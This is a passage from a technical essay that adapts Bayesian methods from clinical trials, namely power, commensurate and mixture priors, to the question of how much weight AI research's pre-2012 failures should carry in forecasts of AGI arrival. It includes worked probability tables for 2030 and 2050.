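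Companies should fix the method in advance too, in some cases before they see the results they plan to borrow. In its short summary *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the FDA asks them to submit the details before the trial starts to leave time for feedback. AGI forecasters can follow this only in part, because they all know how the old era ended, but they can still choose the weight before calculating the forecast and keep it at the next update.

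Some of the safeguards used in drug trials don't transfer to AGI forecasts. The guidance favours methods that borrow less from old results when new ones disagree, but in AI both eras contain only failures, so the results don't disagree. Drug companies also have to convince a regulator who gains nothing if the drug succeeds. Forecasters have no such regulator, but they can ask someone with very different expectations about AGI to set the weight before either of them sees how it affects the forecast.

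## Why the arrival record cannot choose the weight

Medical statisticians often treat the weight as one more unknown and estimate it partly from the new results. An old trial then counts for more the better it agrees with the new one. This method would be little help to an AGI forecaster, because the 15 years since 2012 carry almost no information about the weight.

### Borrowing that depends on agreement

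In the earlier clinical example, 20 of 100 patients recovered in the old trial. Suppose the analysts are about to see results for 30 new patients. At a weight of 0, they think every recovery rate is equally likely, so each number of recoveries from 0 to 30 has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. At full weight, they expect about six recoveries.

The support for a weight is the probability that weight implied for the new results before anyone saw them. If six patients recover, the support for full weight is 15.8%, which is 4.9 times the support for zero weight. If 12 recover, the support for full weight is only 1.4%, and the support for zero weight is 2.4 times as high. If 18 recover, the support for zero weight is about 900 times as high as the support for full weight. Analysts start with a prior over the possible weights and use the support to update it by Bayes' rule.

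The standard way to do this is the normalised power prior:

π(θ, a0 | D0) = π(a0) × L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) / c(a0)

Here π(a0) is the prior on the weight, usually a beta distribution because the weight lies between 0 and 1. The normalising constant is

c(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) dθ

Analysts who fix the weight can ignore this constant, but once the weight can vary, c(a0) varies with it and no longer cancels.

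Ibrahim and Chen left out the constant c(a0) when they first let the weight vary. Duan (2005), in *A Modified Bayesian Power Prior Approach with Applications in Water Quality Evaluation*, found that for success-or-failure data the estimated weight was then close to 0, however well the old and new data agreed. This mattered for water quality because American rules counted only two years of measurements as current, and many sites took only four measurements a year. Duan corrected the problem by dividing by c(a0), and Duan, Ye and Smith (2006) published the method in a journal article, *Evaluating water quality using power priors to incorporate historical information*. Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, also showed that the usual way of estimating the weight was inappropriate. They recommended a modified power prior or a different method.

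### The support from fifteen new failures

For AGI, the support has a simple formula. In Davidson's model with one virtual success, the chance that the next m trials all fail after n failures is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Here n is 56 × a0 and m is 15, so the support for a weight of a0 is

(N − 1 + 56 × a0)/(N − 1 + 56 × a0 + 15)

| First-trial probability | Support at weight 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | Full weight compared with none |
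|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 6.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 12.7 to 1 |
| 1/100 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 91.2% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1/300 | 95.2% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 1.008 to 1 |

The record always supports a higher weight over a lower one, because a forecaster who counts the old failures in full expects more failure than one who ignores them, and more failures followed. But with a first-trial probability of 1/300, both forecasters thought 15 more failures very likely, so the result hardly distinguishes them. If every weight starts out equally likely, the average weight moves from 0.5 to 0.5006. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 6.6%, the same as with the weight fixed at one half.

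The evidence looks much stronger under Laplace's rule, but it mostly shows that Laplace's rule was a bad starting point. The support depends only on the sum N − 1 + 56 × a0, so a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/2 who gives the old era full weight gets the same support, 79.2%, as one with a first-trial probability of 1/58 who ignores it. The new failures favour anything that makes the forecaster more pessimistic, and they can't show whether the pessimism should come from the old record or the initial prior. Under Laplace's rule they favour full weight over zero weight by 12.7 to 1, but the average weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.58 because weights between 0.5 and 1 all have similar support.

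Waiting for more data would not help much. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, even an endless run of further failures would favour full weight over zero weight by at most 1.19 to 1. If AGI arrived in 2027, this would favour zero weight by only 1.17 to 1, because the chances of arrival that year were similar under full weight (1/371) and zero weight (1/315).

Splitting the old era into shorter periods, each with its own weight, doesn't add information either. In the version of the power prior that Ye and colleagues describe for several data sets, the support for a set of weights would depend only on the total number of effective failures, so we could not tell from the new years whether 1960 or 2005 should get more weight.

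Some statisticians skip the prior on the weight and use the weight with the most support, a method known as empirical Bayes. Applied to AGI, this method gives full weight to the old record at every first-trial probability, even when the advantage over zero weight is only 1.008 to 1. The result reflects only that a nearly flat curve is highest at its right-hand end, though it could be mistaken for a finding from the data.

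### The missing constant

Leaving out c(a0) reverses the result. For 56 old failures, the constant is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 56 × a0). Without the division by it, the top of the support formula no longer depends on the weight, and the apparent support becomes proportional to

1/(N − 1 + 56 × a0 + 15)

This falls as the weight rises. Zero weight now beats full weight by 4.5 to 1 under Laplace's rule, 1.5 to 1 with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 1.18 to 1 with 1/300. Empirical Bayes would give the old record no weight.

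Under Laplace's rule, the faulty formula favours zero weight over full weight by 57 to 1 before the forecaster has looked at any data from after 2011. The 15 new failures then correctly favour full weight by 12.7 to 1, which reduces the ratio in favour of zero weight to 4.5 to 1. Chen and colleagues warn that a prior on the weight can look neutral but depend on the old data in this way. Here, a forecaster who thinks they have given weights below 0.1 a 10% chance has actually given them 47%. After the new failures are counted, the forecast for 2050 is 42%, compared with 35% when the constant is included.

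Carvalho and Ibrahim (2020), in *On the normalized power prior*, proved that the constant c(a0) always falls as the weight rises when the data are counts or successes and failures. The probability of any such dataset is below 1, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. Leaving out the constant therefore always shifts the result towards discarding old data.

When the old data contain successes, leaving out the constant also makes the answer depend on how the data were recorded. Analysts can record 20 recoveries among 100 patients one patient at a time or as a total. The two likelihoods differ by a factor of about 5 × 10^20, the number of orders in which the recoveries could have occurred. This factor should not affect the answer, and it cancels when the constant is included. If 12 of the 30 new patients recover, the data then favour zero weight over full weight by 2.4 to 1 under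 either method. Without the constant, they favour zero weight by 238 to 1 if the analysts recorded a total and by about 10^23 to 1 if they recorded individual patients. The AGI calculation avoids this problem because a run of 56 failures can occur in only one order, but leaving out the constant still tilts it towards zero weight.

The faulty formula does have one legitimate use, when the weight is a relative hazard, so that an old year had a0 times the hazard of a new one. The probability of all 71 failures is then (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 56 × a0 + 15), which is the formula without the constant. Lower weights make this probability higher, as they should, because the 56 old failures are less surprising if nobody had a real chance of succeeding.

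A forecaster could use the formula without the constant if they had settled their opinion of the two hazards without knowing how the old era turned out, but nobody choosing a weight in 2026 is in that position. People think AGI was unlikely in 1975 partly because they know it didn't arrive, so leaving out the constant would count the same failures again. Dividing by c(a0) avoids this because it treats the prior on the weight as an opinion formed after seeing the old record. The choice matters little with a first-trial probability of 1/300, where the formula favours zero weight by 1.18 to 1 without the constant and full weight by 1.008 to 1 with it.

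### Why larger samples don't solve the problem

Even in medical trials, which contain successes, a large pair of trials does not always settle the weight. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, assuming normal or success-or-failure data and a beta prior on the weight with parameters p and q. If the old and new estimates are identical and the new sample grows without limit, the posterior for the weight gets no further than a beta distribution with parameters p + 1/2 and q. For a forecaster who starts with every weight equally likely, the average weight rises from 0.5 to no more than 0.6.

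Their example uses two trials of the drug fidaxomicin for a bowel infection. The outcome they counted occurred in 193 of 270 patients (71.5%) in the newer data and 214 of 302 (70.9%) in the older. Data sets rarely match more closely, but the posterior for the weight was still close to the flat prior.

Disagreement has a much stronger effect. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that if the old and new estimates differ by any fixed amount, the weight goes to 0 as both samples grow. This can take a lot of data. When Pawel and colleagues considered a new study with no measurement error and an old estimate three standard errors away, the posterior for the weight had only a slight peak, at around 0.1.

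Pawel and colleagues call the limit on how far agreement can raise the weight undesirable and counterintuitive. Shen and colleagues think that criticism is misguided, because a weight of 1 would require proof that the two data sets come from the same source. But the two groups explain the limit in nearly the same way. The weight describes how much studies of this kind differ from each other, and two studies provide only one comparison, however many patients each has. I. J. Good's era and the present one likewise provide only one comparison, and Shen and colleagues seem right that no statistical method should be expected to learn more from them.

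Neither theorem applies directly to AGI. The proofs treat each likelihood as a bell curve that peaks inside the range of possible values, but the likelihood of a run of failures peaks at the edge, where p is 0. For success-or-failure data, Pawel and colleagues also start from an initial prior whose two parameters are both 0, which makes c(a0) infinite at every weight when there are no successes on record. Han, Ye and Wang (2022), in *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, found a milder form of the problem in ordinary regression, where some standard "uninformative" priors implicitly rule out low weights. In their example with ten old observations, the weight could not go below 0.1 even when the two data sets conflicted strongly. Davidson's initial prior doesn't cause this problem because it is a genuine probability distribution.

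The support formula gives the AGI result without any theorem. If both eras had lasted far longer, with old and new failures in a fixed ratio r, the support for a weight a0 would approach r × a0/(r × a0 + 1). Shen and colleagues' limit for matching data is the square root of this expression, which is also the AGI limit with half a virtual success. With r at 56/15 and one virtual success, a forecaster who starts with every weight equally likely ends with an average weight of 0.59. Laplace's rule already gives about this average, so even millions of years of failure in both eras, in the same ratio, would barely change it.

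The result about disagreement has even less data to apply to here, because the forecast ends when AGI arrives, so the new era can differ from the old one by at most one success. The hazards could also differ even if neither era produced AGI. If the chance of AGI was 0.1% in each old year and 1% in each new one, there would still be an 81% chance that both eras ended without it.

### Priors on the weight

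When the data hardly change the weight, the prior on it determines most of the answer. Analysts often choose a flat prior because it seems neutral. Shen and colleagues instead ask the analyst to state the largest tolerable difference between the old and new results. Their method then searches for the beta prior that would put the weight near 1 if the new data matched the old exactly, and near 0 if they differed by the stated amount, with nearness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A second version searches for the prior that minimizes the average squared error in the final estimate.

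They tried both on a trial of the lupus drug belimumab in 92 children, with data from 1,125 adults as the old evidence. The drug's estimated effect on the log-odds scale was 0.37 in the children and 0.48 in the adults.

| Prior on the weight | Average weight before the new data | 95% interval for the effect in children |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(5.5, 5.5), from the divergence criterion | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
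| Beta(2, 5), from the squared-error criterion | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.89 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| Beta(1, 10), almost no borrowing | 0.09 | −0.13 to 1.00 |

Only the last interval includes zero. So even with more than a thousand patients, the conclusion about whether the drug clearly worked in children depended on the analysts' opinion beforehand about the weight.

An AGI forecaster would struggle to apply these criteria. The new era could have differed from the old by at most one success in about 15 years, or roughly 7 percentage points, and the method can't distinguish agreement from disagreement when the difference is that small. Shen and colleagues' rules of thumb then suggest a Beta(2, 2) prior under the first criterion and a Beta(3, 6) under the second, with averages of 0.5 and 0.33. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these give a 6.6% and a 6.7% chance of AGI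 by 2050. The two figures hardly differ, and I would not read much into either because the rules come from examples with plenty of successes.

Building the prior on the weight from opinions about AI research is more useful. The previous section's forecaster gave 80% to the view that an old year was worth a tenth of a new one and 20% to the view that the two were equal. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 15 new failures raise the 20% to 20.1%. Under Laplace's rule they raise it to 39%, but again mostly because the rule starts out too optimistic. With a sensible initial prior on AGI's arrival, the forecaster can skip the update and use the average weight of 0.28.

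### Evidence from outside the record

To learn about the weight, a forecaster needs a quantity that can be measured in both eras and differs between them, such as computation or research effort. Basing the weight on either one means assuming that the chance of AGI rises and falls with it. The arrival record can't test that assumption, for the same reason that it can't determine the weight.

Intermediate milestones are closer to the goal, and some of them, unlike AGI, have been reached in both eras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster lists 20 abilities AGI would need, and that researchers achieved four of them in the 56 old years and 12 in the 15 new ones. On average, about 18 abilities remained to be achieved in an old year, giving roughly 1,000 chances for success and a rate of 0.4%. About ten remained in a new year, giving 150 chances and a rate of 8%. The old rate is a twentieth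 of the new one, so the weight would be 0.05.

This calculation assumes that whatever speeds up the milestones speeds up AGI by the same factor. Chess gives a reason to doubt this, because many people once saw it as a test of general intelligence, but Deep Blue's victory in 1997 came from methods that did little else. The remaining abilities may also be the ones that deep learning is worst at, in which case the recent rate exaggerates the new era's advantage. Someone who writes the list of milestones today will also naturally think of things that recent systems can do, which would push the weight down. A list published before 2012 would be much better evidence.

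AI has only one pair of eras to compare, but the histories of other technologies could provide more. A forecaster could collect examples of fields that failed for decades with one method and then switched to another, as flight did when light petrol engines became available, and compare each field's rate of success before and after the switch. Since the number of comparisons matters more than the length of each record, 20 short histories would be more useful for choosing the weight than another 20 years of AI research.

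This approach assumes that the switch to deep learning resembles the switches in the collection. The forecaster would also have to include fields that changed methods and still failed, which are harder to find because fewer people write about them. Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies had the same gap, since all of them succeeded. If the collection held only successes, every change of method in it would appear to work, and a forecaster who relied on it would give the old failures too little weight.

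## Commensurate and mixture priors as alternatives

A power prior uses a single success rate for the whole record and gives the old years less weight in estimating it. Some forecasters believe that AI research had one rate before 2012 and another afterward, and that the earlier rate is a rough guide to the later one. Others are unsure whether the old years are relevant at all. Medical statisticians have developed the commensurate prior for the first situation and the robust mixture prior for the second.

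### Two rates with a tie between them

Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues introduced the commensurate prior in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information*. They wanted to borrow from old trials without going badly wrong when old and new results conflict, since borrowing then can produce false positives or make a trial longer and more expensive. In *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012) adapted the prior to more kinds of data. They were concerned with cases where it is very hard to estimate how much studies differ from each other because only a few old ones exist, and AGI forecasting is an extreme case because it has only one old era.

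If θ0 is the unknown quantity in the old study and θ is its counterpart in the new one, the prior is

θ | θ0, τ ~ N(θ0, 1/τ)

This means that θ is normally distributed with mean θ0 and variance 1/τ, where τ (tau) is the precision. A high precision keeps θ close to θ0, and a low one allows them to differ more. The old data inform θ0 at full weight but affect θ only through this distribution. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* gives this as the main difference from the power prior, which has one parameter for both studies.

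A normal distribution includes negative numbers, so it can't describe a probability or a hazard directly. Bennett and colleagues avoid this problem for recovery rates by working with log odds. For AGI, the log of the hazard is more convenient, because a fixed difference between logs is a fixed ratio between hazards. The standard deviation is σ = 1/√τ. A forecaster who chooses σ = 0.5 is 95% sure that the new hazard is within a factor of 2.7 of the old one. The factor is 7 for σ = 1 and 50 for σ = 2.

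### Uncertainty about the tie

An analyst who can't choose a precision can put a prior on it. The usual choice is a spike-and-slab prior, which mixes a narrow peak at a high precision with a broad, low distribution near zero. The spike represents the case where the two studies are practically the same, and the slab represents the case where they may be very different. In the software that Chen and colleagues use, the default spike is near a precision of 200 and the slab is roughly uniform from 0 to 3. *Bayesian sample size determination using commensurate priors to leverage preexperimental data* replaces the spike and slab with two gamma distributions, which make the algebra easier. The weight between them expresses the analyst's scepticism about the old data.

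On the log-hazard scale, a precision of 200 would mean that the two eras' hazards almost certainly differ by less than 15%, which few people believe about 1975 and 2025. Chen and colleagues warn that the meaning of a given precision depends on the model, so their defaults need checking for each problem.

The AGI record contains too little information for that check. In the standard example, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and equal starting probabilities for the spike and the slab, the 15 new failures raise the probability of the spike from 50% to 50.8%. The failures are about as uninformative here as they were about the discount weight. The forecast is 1.3% for 2030 and 6.8% for 2050, and it depends almost entirely on the settings, so an AGI forecaster might as well choose σ directly and explain the choice.

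### The standard example

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the initial belief about the old era's hazard is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/299 a year. The 56 old failures lower the mean to 1/355. (A hazard of 1/355 gives a 1/356 chance of success in a year, which is the figure from Davidson's formula.)

Suppose the new hazard is r times the old one. Averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the old hazard, the chance of getting through t new years without AGI is 355/(355 + r × t). The commensurate prior makes r uncertain too, so the forecaster averages this expression over all values of r, weighting each by its probability. Calling the result S(t), the chance of AGI within m years, given 15 new failures, is

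1 − S(15 + m)/S(15)

The average has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can compute it by summing the expression over a fine grid of values of log r.

| Standard deviation (σ) | Expected hazard before new failures | After 15 new failures | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same hazard) | 1/355 | 1/370 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 1/313 | 1/336 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 1/215 | 1/267 | 1.5% | 7.7% |
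| 2 | 1/48 | 1/183 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

The first row matches the power prior at full weight. The forecasts in the last two rows exceed 7.1%, the highest forecast for 2050 that any discount weight can produce from this first-trial probability.

### Why a looser tie raises the forecast

The forecast rises with σ even though, under the prior, the hazard is as likely to have fallen since 2011 as to have risen, because increases and decreases of the same ratio don't cancel when averaged. If the hazard is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, its average is (10 + 0.1)/2, or about five, times the old value. For a normal distribution on the log scale, the average is the old value multiplied by exp(σ²/2). This factor is 1.13 for σ = 0.5, 1.65 for σ = 1 and 7.4 for σ = 2.

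New failures undo much of this, because they count most against the highest hazards. With σ = 2, the expected hazard falls from 1/48 to 1/183 after 15 failures. The default slab includes precisions close to zero, so the expected hazard before any new failures is infinite, but the forecast for 2050 is still an ordinary 7.6%.

A forecaster may not want any of this increase. A forecaster who says "I don't know how the hazard changed" could mean that its median stayed the same, as the standard commensurate prior assumes, or that its average did. To keep the average fixed, the forecaster lowers the centre by σ²/2. With σ = 1, the chance of AGI by 2050 is then 5.2%, below the 6.1% for identical hazards, because the estimate of an uncertain hazard falls faster with each new failure. Doubt about the tie can therefore raise or lower the forecast depending on the convention used, which the forecaster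 should state.

Raising σ to loosen the tie further doesn't reproduce a power prior that ignores the old data. The chance of AGI by 2050 peaks at about 10% when σ is near 3, drops to 5.8% when σ is 10, and approaches zero as σ grows without bound. When σ is very large, the prior spreads the hazard over so many orders of magnitude that AGI should either have arrived almost at once or be extremely remote, and fifteen years without AGI rule out the first possibility.

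A power prior with a weight of 0 gives 7.1% because it returns to the initial prior, which still includes everything Davidson inferred from other ambitious technologies. In the commensurate prior, that evidence is about the old hazard and affects the new one only through the link between them, so removing the link discards both that evidence and the 56 failures.

Medical statisticians seldom have to worry about this because they usually start with a nearly flat initial prior, which holds little information to lose. For normal data and a flat prior, the algebra behind Chen and Ibrahim's guide value also matches each precision to a discount weight. The two priors therefore continue to agree as the precision and the weight go to zero together. They disagree for AGI because Davidson's initial prior is worth 300 observations.

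### Stating that deep learning helped

The commensurate prior is useful for AGI forecasts mainly because forecasters can shift its centre. Hobbs and colleagues centre the new quantity on the old one, which makes sense for two groups of similar patients. A forecaster who thinks deep learning tripled the hazard can instead add log 3 to the centre and use σ for the uncertainty about that factor.

| Factor by which the hazard rose | 2030, factor known exactly | 2050, factor known exactly | 2030, σ = 1 | 2050, σ = 1 |
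|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 15.3% | 3.3% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 32.2% | 6.7% | 28.4% |

A factor of 3 more than doubles the forecast for 2050, to 15.3%. A discount weight of 1/3 implies the same ratio between the eras but gives only 6.7%, because it lowers the old hazard and leaves the new one unchanged. To get 15.3% from a power prior with that weight, a forecaster would also have to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/101.

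Growth in computation suggested a relative hazard of about 0.3 for the old years, so each new year counts slightly more than three times as much as an old one. Before accepting 15.3%, a forecaster should check it against the 25% chance of AGI within a century behind Davidson's 1/300. If the years from 2012 to 2055 count triple, the century from 1956 contains 188 trials, and the chance of AGI within it is 39%. Restoring the 25% requires a first-trial probability of 1/565 for the old era, which lowers the forecast for 2050 to 9.8%. The 15.3% forecast is right only for someone who thinks deep learning made AI research more promising than ambitious fields usually are, and who didn't expect such a breakthrough when they settled on 25%.

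### Mixing two priors

The robust mixture prior keeps two priors side by side. One uses the old data and gets a weight w, and the other ignores them and gets the rest. After the new results come in, each prior's weight changes according to how well it predicted them. If P1 is the probability that the first prior gave to the new results and P0 is the probability that the second gave them, the new weight on the first is

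w × P1 / (w × P1 + (1 − w) × P0)

In the medical version that Chen and colleagues describe, the first prior comes from a hierarchical model of the old trials and the second is vague, spreading belief over a very wide range. If the new patients look nothing like the old ones, the vague prior's weight rises and the old trials lose their influence.

A vague fallback is a poor choice for AGI. The obvious one is Laplace's rule, which starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to Laplace's rule, counting from 2012, and half to a prior that has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and counts the full record. The 15 new failures cut the weight on Laplace's rule to 6%, but it still supplies well over a third of the resulting 9.4% forecast for 2050, because it gives AGI a 60% chance by then. The full-record prior alone gives 6.1%, so most of the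 difference comes from a starting belief that hardly anyone holds. Using the same first-trial probability in both priors is better, because they then differ only in how they treat the old record.

### Averaging over start years

Davidson used a mixture prior without calling it one. His central forecast gave 85% of the weight to a count of failures starting in 1956 and 15% to one starting in 2000. Both counts began from the same first-trial probability, but the later one left out 44 years of failure. His high-end forecast gave the later count 80% of the weight.

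Both versions assign probabilities to the years from 2000 onward, so the 27 failures in those years update the weights. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those failures had a probability of 92.7% under the 1956 version and 91.7% under the 2000 version. The weight on the 1956 version therefore rises from 85% to 85.1%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 6.2%. With the high-end weights and a first-trial probability of 1/100, that chance is 15.2%.

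The updating matters much more when the starting belief is optimistic. The next table shows forecasts for 2050 from an equal mixture of a power prior that ignores the 56 old failures and one that counts them in full.

| First-trial probability | Ignoring old failures | Counting them in full | Average with weights fixed at 50% | Weight on the full record after 15 new failures | Forecast with updated weights |
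|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 93% | 27.6% |
| 1/100 | 17.4% | 12.4% | 14.9% | 51% | 14.8% |
| 1/300 | 7.1% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 50.2% | 6.6% |

Under Laplace's rule, the prior that ignores the old failures assigned only a 1 in 16 chance to 15 more failures, so it loses nearly all its weight. In the other two rows, updating makes little difference.

### Why the weights must change

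Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through some examples with a red button. In one, a single coin toss has determined whether each press has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of the 80% side from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press to 14%. With the weights fixed at one half, the forecast would stay at 40.5% however many presses were silent.

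His other argument is that fixed weights produce contradictions. Alex gives equal weight to two theories, one in which each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and one in which the button never makes a sound. Alex must therefore think there is at least a 50% chance of never hearing anything. But if Alex never updates, each press has a 25% chance of a sound, and the chance of hearing one within three presses is 58%. These probabilities are inconsistent, so someone could guarantee a profit by betting with Alex on suitable terms.

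The same thing happens with AGI. Suppose a forecaster using the equal mixture under Laplace's rule gives each prior a weight of 50% at the end of 2026. Averaging the two priors' forecasts gives a 42.5% chance of AGI by 2050. If the forecaster instead averages the two chances for each year, keeping the weights equal, and combines the 24 years, the result is 45.1%. Updating the weights each year brings this down to 42.5%, because every year without AGI moves some weight to the more pessimistic prior.

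This example proves that weights must change as new evidence arrives, but it doesn't establish when they were last correct. Davidson's rule is that the initial weights should not reflect the failures so far. Someone who chooses equal weights today after considering the whole history of AI has already used those failures, and updating on them again would count them twice. For that person, 42.5% is the consistent forecast and 27.6% is too low. Anyone who reports a mixture therefore has to give the date to which the weights apply.

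In Davidson's calculations, updating mostly reduced the weight of the extreme models. He gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, and the failures up to 2020 cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%. His forecast probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 9.5% to 5.4%. When he mixed a calendar-year model with an aggressive one based on computation, the second model's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the forecast fell from 13% to 8.3%. But when the computation model had a very late start date, its weight rose slightly, to 55%, because it began counting so soon before the forecast that almost no failures counted against it.

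Davidson also treated the possibility that AGI can never be built as a model in the mixture. This model predicts failure every year, so it gains weight each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Its weight rose from 20% to 23% by 2020 when the alternative was a first-trial probability of 1/300, and to 67% when the alternative was 1/10. He thought the second update was implausibly large, and took it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. In the standard example, which uses 1/300, the same initial 20% grows to 24% by the end of 2026 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 6.1% to 4.7%.

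### Mixing theories as well as weights

The two components of a mixture can also start from different beliefs about AGI. A mixture can therefore include the view that AGI was impossible until computation became cheap, which no single discount weight could represent.

Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave even odds to two theories. On the fast theory, AGI had no chance before 2012 and a first-trial probability of 1/20 from then on. On the slow theory, the first-trial probability was 1/300 from 1956. The 56 failures before 2012 were certain under the fast theory, so they raise its probability from 50% to 54%. The 15 failures since then lower it to 41%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is 41% under the fast theory and 6% under the slow one. The combined forecast is 4.9% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050.

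Nobody in 1956 held the fast theory with a start date of 2012, which weakens this calculation. A forecaster who proposes it today has fitted the date to the history, so should give it less than even odds. With an initial probability of 20% on the fast theory, the forecast for 2050 is 11.3%.

### Choosing among the three

| Prior | What it assumes | What it can express | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
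| Power prior | One success rate, with old failures counting for a fixed fraction | Partial doubt about the old record, or a lower hazard in old years | The forecaster can defend a rough weight and wants a result that readers can check by hand |
| Commensurate prior | Two hazards whose ratio is uncertain | A belief that deep learning raised the hazard, and by roughly how much | The forecaster has an opinion about the change itself |
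| Robust mixture prior | One of two or more accounts is right | Rival theories, each with its own start date and first-trial probability | The forecaster is torn between accounts that a compromise would misrepresent |

The power prior is probably enough for someone with no view on whether deep learning brought AGI closer. At half weight and a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gives 6.6% for 2050, the same as the equal mixture, with much less work. Most people who follow AI do have a view, and the shifted commensurate prior requires them to state it as a number that others can dispute.

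Ibrahim and colleagues describe a commensurate power prior, which combines the methods. It ties two separate parameters together and discounts the old data, and the strength of the tie guides the discount. In a trial with hundreds of patients, the data may help separate the two effects. An AGI forecaster who used both methods would discount the old failures for being old and then loosen their connection to the present for much the same reason.

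## How far the discount moves the probabilities for 2030 and 2050

For most reasonable starting beliefs, the discount weight hardly changes the forecast. The tables below give the standard example with one virtual success, 15 new failures at full weight, and the 56 old failures at a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column divides the forecast at zero weight by the forecast at full weight.

**AGI by the end of 2030**

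| First-trial probability | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20.0% | 8.3% | 5.3% | 3.80 |
| 1/50 | 5.9% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 1.82 |
| 1/100 | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.47 |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.18 |
| 1/1000 | 0.39% | 0.38% | 0.37% | 1.06 |

**AGI by the end of 2050**

| First-trial probability | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
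| 1/2 (Laplace) | 60.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 2.40 |
| 1/50 | 27.3% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 1.64 |
| 1/100 | 17.4% | 14.5% | 12.4% | 1.41 |
| 1/300 | 7.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 1.17 |
| 1/1000 | 2.31% | 2.25% | 2.19% | 1.05 |

The starting probability can affect the 2050 forecast more than the discount does. If two forecasters both start at 1/300, but one counts the old record in full and the other ignores it, their probabilities for 2050 differ by one percentage point. If both ignore the old record but one starts at 1/100 and the other at 1/1000, the difference is 15 points.

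### The largest effect the discount can have

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within m years is m/(N + 14 + m) at zero weight and m/(N + 70 + m) at full weight. Dividing the first by the second gives the largest factor by which the discount can raise a forecast:

1 + 56/(N + 14 + m)

In the fraction, 56 is the number of old failures, and the denominator is everything else that lowers the forecast, mostly N. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 has a prior worth 300 observations, so adding or removing 56 makes little difference. If the forecaster starts at 1/2, the prior is worth only two observations and the old record outweighs everything else.

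The factor is largest for forecasts of a single year. Even a forecaster who was almost certain of success on the first trial (N close to 1) could raise the chance for 2027 by a factor of at most 4.5. The factor falls over longer periods because the chance of many years without AGI depends partly on how the forecaster would react to further failures during those years.

By the same formula, the discount can double the 2030 forecast only if N is 38 or less, and the 2050 forecast only if N is 18 or less. Davidson thought it would be difficult to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50, so within his range no choice of weight can double either forecast. When N is above about 540, the choice of weight changes both forecasts by less than a tenth.

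### Which years does 1/300 describe?

All of this assumes that the first-trial probability describes a year in the new era, so a low weight discounts only the old years. But a forecaster who chose 1/300 could equally well have had an old-era year in mind. In that case, if an old year was only a0 times as promising as a new one, the first-trial probability for a new year should be higher than 1/300.

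With a weight of 0.1, the 56 old failures count as 5.6. If the first-trial probability was 1/300 for an old year, it is 1/30 for a new one, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24/(30 + 5.6 + 15 + 23), or about 33%. If the first-trial probability is instead 1/300 for a new year, the chance by 2050 is 7%.

| Discount weight | 2030, if 1/300 is a new year | 2030, if 1/300 is an old year | 2050, if 1/300 is a new year | 2050, if 1/300 is an old year |
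|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 16.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 32.6% |

(The commensurate prior gave 7.3% and 32.2% for a tenfold rise. It multiplied the hazard by ten, and this calculation multiplies the yearly probability.)

The same discount weight can be nearly irrelevant or the most important number in the forecast, depending on which era the first-trial probability describes. Readers can't judge the effect of a published weight unless the forecaster also states that era.

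Davidson's reference classes don't all support the same reading. He chose 1/300 assuming that the effort put into AI was typical of a scientific field, and only afterwards adjusted for the unusually fast growth in researchers and computation. This favours the old-year reading if AI before 2012 was a fairly typical field and has since become an exceptional one.

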